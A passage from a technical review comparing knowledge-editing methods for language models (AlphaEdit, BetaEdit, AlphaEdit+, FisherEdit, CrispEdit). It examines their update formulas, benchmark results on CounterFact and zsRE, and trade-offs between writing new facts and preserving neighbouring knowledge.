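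The printed examples look better than that. One edit was meant to make GPT-2 XL place Lower Assam, a region of India, in Romania. In a sample after MEMIT's edits, the model kept repeating "Mediterranean" and "Marine". After AlphaEdit's edits, it wrote readable sentences about where to stay, but recommended "Bari, the capital of Romania". Bari is in Italy, and Romania's capital is Bucharest. Without a sample from the unedited GPT-2 XL, we can't tell whether editing caused this mistake.

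### Newer models

Suresh and Hariharan also applied AlphaEdit to five models outside the original experiments, again with 2,000 CounterFact edits:

| Model | Efficacy | Specificity, unedited | Specificity, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.80 | 84.01 | 79.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.45 | 87.14 | 66.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.70 | 85.12 | 59.97 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 48.85 | 54.46 | 49.70 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 45.25 | 86.08 | 55.24 |

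The results vary across newer models. Qwen2.5-3B lost only four points of specificity, less than any of the original three models, while learning almost every new fact. The two small Llama models lost between 20 and 26 points.

AlphaEdit failed to write the facts into Gemma 2 and also seems to have broken the model. Efficacy rose from 12.8 to 45.25, and efficacy and specificity add up to about 100, so the model was close to guessing. On zsRE, its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 12.39 to 0.50.

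Suresh and Hariharan blame the normalization step, but the ridge strength may also be at fault, since *SCAN* needed a much higher one for Gemma 2 than for Llama. Suresh and Hariharan chose new layers to edit for each model but describe no change to the ridge strength. If they kept the usual value, AlphaEdit's updates to Gemma 2 may have been far too large.

The Phi-3 scores are weak evidence about AlphaEdit, because the unedited model already scored close to chance. After "The capital of France is", it gave " Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and " Berlin" 0.00017, although it wrote fluent and accurate text when generating freely. The tokenizer may have caused these low probabilities. The evaluation splits " Paris" into two tokens, and the first appears to be a bare space. If so, the test measured how likely Phi-3 was to write an extra space before the city's name, which would be unlikely for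 any city.

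## Can the constraints be combined or replaced by something better?

Four editors from 2026 each change a different part of AlphaEdit's protection. BetaEdit adds MEMIT's covariance penalty to the projection, and AlphaEdit+ relaxes the projection when it blocks an edit. FisherEdit and CrispEdit try to preserve the model's predictions instead of one layer's outputs. The results for each editor come from its designers, whose main experiments don't compare the four with one another.

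### BetaEdit: covariance inside the projection

AlphaEdit penalizes directions just below its threshold no more than rare ones, so its edits leak into ordinary text. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues keep the form Δ = BP but put MEMIT's penalty back into the objective. The update becomes

Δ = RK1ᵀP (K1K1ᵀP + KpKpᵀP + λ_C·CP + λ_R·I)⁻¹.

The only new term is λ_C·CP. It raises the penalty in a direction that P keeps from λ_R to λ_R + λ_C·cᵢ, where cᵢ is the eigenvalue for that direction. With λ_R at 10 and λ_C at 3,000, one of the values they tested, the penalty rises from 10 to 67 for an eigenvalue of 0.019, but only to 10.3 for an eigenvalue of 0.0001.

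BetaEdit also recomputes P every 1,000 edits, using the eigenvectors of λ_C·C + KpKpᵀ, so that the projection also accounts for earlier edits. Each edited subject's key enters this sum at full weight, whereas a rare name contributes almost nothing to the average C. With a threshold of 0.02, the part of an earlier key that remains after the new projection has a squared length below 0.02.

This protects earlier edits very well, but it also prevents a second edit to the same subject. If one edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, P is recomputed, and another edit then changes the tower's height, BetaEdit writes less than 0.2% of the second change at each layer, provided the key hasn't shifted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles several edits to one subject poorly.

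Each earlier edit can also use up a direction, so after 9,000 edits to different subjects, as few as 5,336 of Llama-3-8B's 14,336 directions might remain. BetaEdit still worked at that scale. The table gives efficacy, then specificity, after 10,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time. Both metrics count only the model's top prediction, and all three editors use a history term.

| Editor | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
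|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.2 / 2.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0 / 0.0 | 82.6 / 3.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| BetaEdit | 78.5 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 4.1 | 73.2 / 10.2 |

General knowledge also survived. After these edits, Llama scored 57.4 on MMLU and Qwen scored 59.2, whereas a collapsed model scores 10. Neighbouring facts did much worse, with specificity falling from 21.8 to 10.2 on Llama and from 14.0 to 3.8 on Qwen. At 5,000 edits, where MEMIT still worked, it and BetaEdit had nearly the same specificity on every model. BetaEdit postpones collapse, but there is little sign that it protects neighbouring facts better before then.

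Liu and colleagues also removed each of the two changes separately. On Llama and Qwen, removing either one reduced efficacy to zero within 5,000 CounterFact edits. On GPT-J, efficacy was about 96 with both changes and with either one removed. The refreshed projection also seems useful on its own, because adding it to MEMIT and two related editors kept them working through 10,000 edits on GPT-J and Llama.

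The case for restoring the covariance penalty is less clear. Without the refreshed projection, BetaEdit is essentially MEMIT with a history term, a fixed projection and a ridge penalty. This version collapsed on Llama by 5,000 edits, although MEMIT with a history term did not. The reason may be that BetaEdit's covariance weight, λ_C, is lower than the 15,000 MEMIT uses. Liu and colleagues found that a weight of 10,000 was high enough to restrict BetaEdit's edits.

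The published formula also leaves the role of λ_C unclear. If the threshold of 0.02 applies to λ_C·C + KpKpᵀ, as printed, then right after a refresh the covariance penalty in any direction that P keeps is below 0.02, which is negligible next to a ridge strength of 10. A larger λ_C would then protect ordinary text mainly by making P remove more directions.

### AlphaEdit+: relaxing the projection

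A projection can also be too strict. When it removes most of a key, p is small and AlphaEdit leaves a large fraction of the residual, λ_R / (λ_R + p), unwritten. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEdit+*, relate this to a measure of conflict, s, which is the highest cosine similarity between the new key and any preserved key, ignoring sign. For a key of length one they replace p with 1 − s², so the unwritten fraction is

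λ_R / (λ_R + 1 − s²).

With λ_R at 0.1, the value used for a single edit, AlphaEdit leaves 9% of the edit unwritten when s is 0, 22% when s is 0.8 and 51% when s is 0.95. When s is 1, it writes nothing.

Replacing p with 1 − s² assumes that the most similar preserved key lies entirely in directions that P removes. AlphaEdit's threshold often makes this false, because a rarely mentioned town can be in the sample and P can still leave most of its key intact. For an edit to that town, s would be 1 and 1 − s² would be 0, yet AlphaEdit could write most of the edit.

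To test the effect of conflict, Liu, Zhang and colleagues turned Wikipedia facts into edits, such as one that moves the Indian village of Bahrawal from Bhopal district to Indore district. They mixed 200 such edits with 800 from zsRE and grouped them by s. AlphaEdit's score fell by an average of 11.82% from the group with the least conflict (0.5 to 0.6) to the group with the most (0.9 to 1.0). The formula predicts that the fraction written should fall from about 87% to 49%. Scores need not follow that fraction closely, but the modest decline is consistent with a projection that leaves most of each key intact.

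AlphaEdit+ restores removed eigenvectors to P one at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalue, and stops when the next one would lower the objective by less than a set amount. This in effect raises the threshold τ separately for each batch. The objective contains only the fit to the new facts, the history term and the ridge penalty, so it doesn't measure harm to preserved text. Adding a direction can never raise the objective's minimum, so the only limit on how much protection is lost is the improvement that the researchers require from each added direction.

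AlphaEdit+ also weakens the history term where edits conflict. It weights each earlier key by one minus that key's highest similarity to any new key. If one edit moves the Space Needle to Paris and a later edit changes its height, the earlier key gets a weight of zero. AlphaEdit+ would therefore write the new height and stop protecting the move, while BetaEdit would block the new height to preserve the move.

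AlphaEdit+ makes a third change, to the target values for the 20% of edits with the largest residuals. It first sets each target halfway between the old value and the new one, then moves it closer to the new one in up to ten rounds. It stops when its score on a validation set, made partly from paraphrases of the edits, no longer improves. The other editors have no such validation set.

Ablations on their full set of 3,500 edits give the clearest view of the relaxed projection. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

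| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaEdit+ | 96.97 | 82.10 | 30.22 |
| Original projection | 93.79 | 76.98 | 32.60 |
| No gradual targets | 90.50 | 78.30 | 30.78 |

Relaxing the projection raised efficacy by 3.2 points and generalization by 5.1 but lowered specificity by 2.4, as one would expect from a weaker constraint. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, however, specificity was higher with the relaxed projection. The gradual targets mattered more for efficacy on Llama, so the relaxed projection doesn't explain the whole improvement.

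Most of these edits come from zsRE, whose specificity questions rarely detect harm to neighbours. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also repeated AlphaEdit's original test with 2,000 CounterFact edits. AlphaEdit+ had higher specificity than AlphaEdit on Llama (70.20 against 67.50) and GPT-J (78.50 against 75.43), with slightly higher efficacy on both. The test doesn't show which of the three changes produced these gains. The extra rounds also take time. On GPT-2 XL, the full set of edits took 957 seconds with AlphaEdit+ and 418 with AlphaEdit.

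### FisherEdit: a KL penalty on the weights

The covariance penalty ignores whether a change to a layer's output affects the model's answers, and FisherEdit tries to correct this. Yang and colleagues keep the fit to new edits and the history term, but replace the projection and the plain ridge with a separate penalty for each weight:

‖ΔK1 − R‖² + ‖ΔKp‖² + λ_F Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ².

Here Fᵢⱼ estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to the weight in row i and column j, and λ_F sets the overall strength. The penalty doesn't link different rows, so each row of the update has its own solution:

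δᵢ = rᵢK1ᵀ (K1K1ᵀ + KpKpᵀ + λ_F·Dᵢ)⁻¹,

where rᵢ is the ith row of R and Dᵢ has the ith row of F on its diagonal.

The choice of F comes from a KL divergence. Let q₀(y | x) be the original model's probability that token y follows text x, and q_Δ(y | x) the edited model's. The average change in predictions over some reference text is

L(Δ) = average over x of D_KL( q₀(· | x) ‖ q_Δ(· | x) ).

To approximate L for small updates, list the entries of Δ as one vector u and expand around u = 0. The constant term is zero because the two models are then identical. The gradient of the divergence for one text is

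−Σ_y q₀ ∇log q = −Σ_y ∇q = −∇(Σ_y q) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. The second derivative is the Fisher information matrix,

G = average over x of Σ_y q₀ (∇log q)(∇log q)ᵀ,

with the gradients taken at the original weights. The first term that remains is therefore quadratic:

L(Δ) ≈ ½ uᵀGu ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ².

The last step keeps only the diagonal of G, because the full matrix would have a row and a column for every weight in W.

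ROME's KL term behaves in the same way for a small change to the value vector. ROME puts the two distributions in the opposite order, but the quadratic term is the same either way. FisherEdit applies the idea to the weights instead of one vector, and uses general reference text instead of one prompt about the subject. However, ROME computes the actual divergence at every step of its search, while FisherEdit uses an approximation that can fail when the total update is large.

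Using only the diagonal of the covariance also loses information about how key entries vary together. Suppose two entries are equal in every key. Within one row of the weight matrix, raising the weight on one entry by 1 and lowering the weight on the other by 1 leaves the layer's output unchanged. A diagonal penalty still penalizes this change, and by the same amount as raising both weights by 1, which does change the output.

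Yang and colleagues estimate F by averaging squared gradients over 1,000 MMLU questions. They use the given answers, although the derivation calls for the model's own predictions. The estimate took 17.7 minutes, compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit's projection, and using only 50 questions gave nearly the same editing scores. Each batch of 100 edits took 213 seconds, compared with 196 for AlphaEdit.

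### How much does FisherEdit gain?

After 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, FisherEdit's average of efficacy, generalization and specificity was higher than AlphaEdit's by 1.10 points on Llama-3-8B, 2.37 on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.39 on Olmo-3-7B. On Qwen, nearly all of the lead came from generalization, where FisherEdit scored 71.08 and AlphaEdit scored 64.15. FisherEdit's specificity was only 0.30 points higher.

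Part of FisherEdit's lead over AlphaEdit comes from the ridge strength used for AlphaEdit. Yang and colleagues tried four strengths, and FisherEdit's lead over the best of them shrank to 0.29 points on Llama, 1.89 on Qwen and 0.98 on Olmo.

They also repeated the Llama comparison with three random seeds, each of which shuffled the edits:

| Average over three seeds | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
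|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.69 | 90.17 | 73.75 |
| FisherEdit | 99.79 | 92.68 | 73.91 |

The specificity scores are practically equal. FisherEdit's advantage here is that its edits work on more paraphrases, with about the same harm to neighbours.

The Fisher weights matter. With the edits in their original order, replacing the Fisher weights with equal ones lowered specificity by 3.46 points. Random weights lowered all three scores, so an uneven penalty isn't enough. In another test, giving a typical penalty to only the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values lowered specificity by 1.65 points. But adding AlphaEdit's projection to a uniform penalty recovers most of the lost specificity, and the remaining gap of 0.73 points is smaller than what FisherEdit loses when the edits are shuffled.

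FisherEdit may have more of an advantage on general text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and Llama's perplexity on WikiText rose from 10.83 after 200 edits with FisherEdit to 11.11 after 1,000. Yang and colleagues report larger increases for AlphaEdit.

The FisherEdit experiments stop at about 1,000 edits, and longer runs would take a lot of computation. For every row of W, the editor solves a system with one equation for each new or earlier key. Part of the computation grows with the cube of the number of equations, so ten times as many edits would make that part a thousand times as large.

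### CrispEdit: projection by curvature

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) also protects predictions, but with a projection. It fine-tunes the down-projection matrices of five layers directly on the new facts, without using a target value or a key at the end of the subject's name. At each step, it removes the parts of the gradient that would most change predictions on reference text.

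Their approximation, K-FAC, keeps more structure than a diagonal. Let g be the gradient of a prediction's log-probability with respect to the layer's output. An update changes that log-probability by about gᵀΔk. If g and k are independent, the average squared change is

tr(SΔCΔᵀ), where S is the average of ggᵀ.

When S is the identity, this is the average disturbance tr(ΔCΔᵀ) that ROME and MEMIT minimize. MEMIT accounts only for which keys an update affects, while CrispEdit also accounts for how much the resulting changes in output affect predictions. CrispEdit can therefore change the weights along a common key direction if the resulting change in output barely affects the model's predictions. AlphaEdit removes the part of the update along that direction, whatever change in output it would produce.

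Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's exact null space lies inside the null space defined by curvature, because an update that leaves a layer's output unchanged on the reference text can't change the predictions either. They conclude that AlphaEdit is more restrictive, but the proof doesn't apply to the approximate null space that AlphaEdit uses in practice.

Their cleanest comparison uses a small image classifier. They trained it on handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing, varying only the type of projection. Projections based on curvature preserved more accuracy on digits than one based on the covariance of layer inputs, at the same accuracy on clothing. This is direct evidence for protecting outputs, although learning a new image task is quite different from editing a fact in a language model, such as the location of the Space Needle.

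The language-model results are harder to interpret. Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, let the model answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. The table gives efficacy with and without a question-answering context, followed by scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Adam-NSCL is a fine-tuning method that projects gradients using the covariance of keys.

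| Editor | With context | Without context | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.2 | 0.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.3 | 1.6 | 67.4 | 18.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 19.1 | 1.7 | 68.6 | 16.5 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 66.5 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

The sequential version of CrispEdit is the fairer match for AlphaEdit. It wrote fewer of the new facts but left the model's general abilities almost intact. CrispEdit and AlphaEdit differ in far more than their constraints, so comparing CrispEdit with Adam-NSCL is more informative. Both project gradients during fine-tuning, but Adam-NSCL did little better than fine-tuning without a projection, whereas CrispEdit succeeded on both edits and general tasks. The comparison would be stronger if an independent group had tuned both methods.

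AlphaEdit's results here also look unusually poor. Suresh and Hariharan found almost no drop in its MMLU score on Llama-3-8B after 3,000 edits, while Ikram and colleagues report a drop of 22 points on the instruction-tuned version. The models and scoring methods differ, but the discrepancy is large enough to be a reason for caution about the size of CrispEdit's lead.

### Protecting keys or protecting outputs?

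The evidence that protecting outputs works is stronger for general abilities than for neighbouring facts. CrispEdit's main comparison doesn't test neighbours, and FisherEdit's specificity matched AlphaEdit's once the edits were shuffled. The choice of reference text may explain this. If neither the Wikipedia samples nor the MMLU questions cover the location of Pike Place Market, an edit can change the model's answer about it without any penalty for that change, whether the constraint uses keys or predictions.

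In principle, protecting outputs could preserve one fact about a subject while another is edited, which protecting keys can't do. The Space Needle's height and location share a key, so preserving that key to protect the height would also block the new location. An output-based constraint could instead include "The Space Needle has a height of" in its reference text and resist only the changes that affect the height. It would then favour updates that move the tower to Paris without changing its height. FisherEdit's diagonal penalty could do this only crudely, and K-FAC's average over many texts would make the protection less precise. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the Fisher values on reasoning examples to protect reasoning, but neither they nor Ikram and colleagues report a test with reference prompts about the edited subjects.
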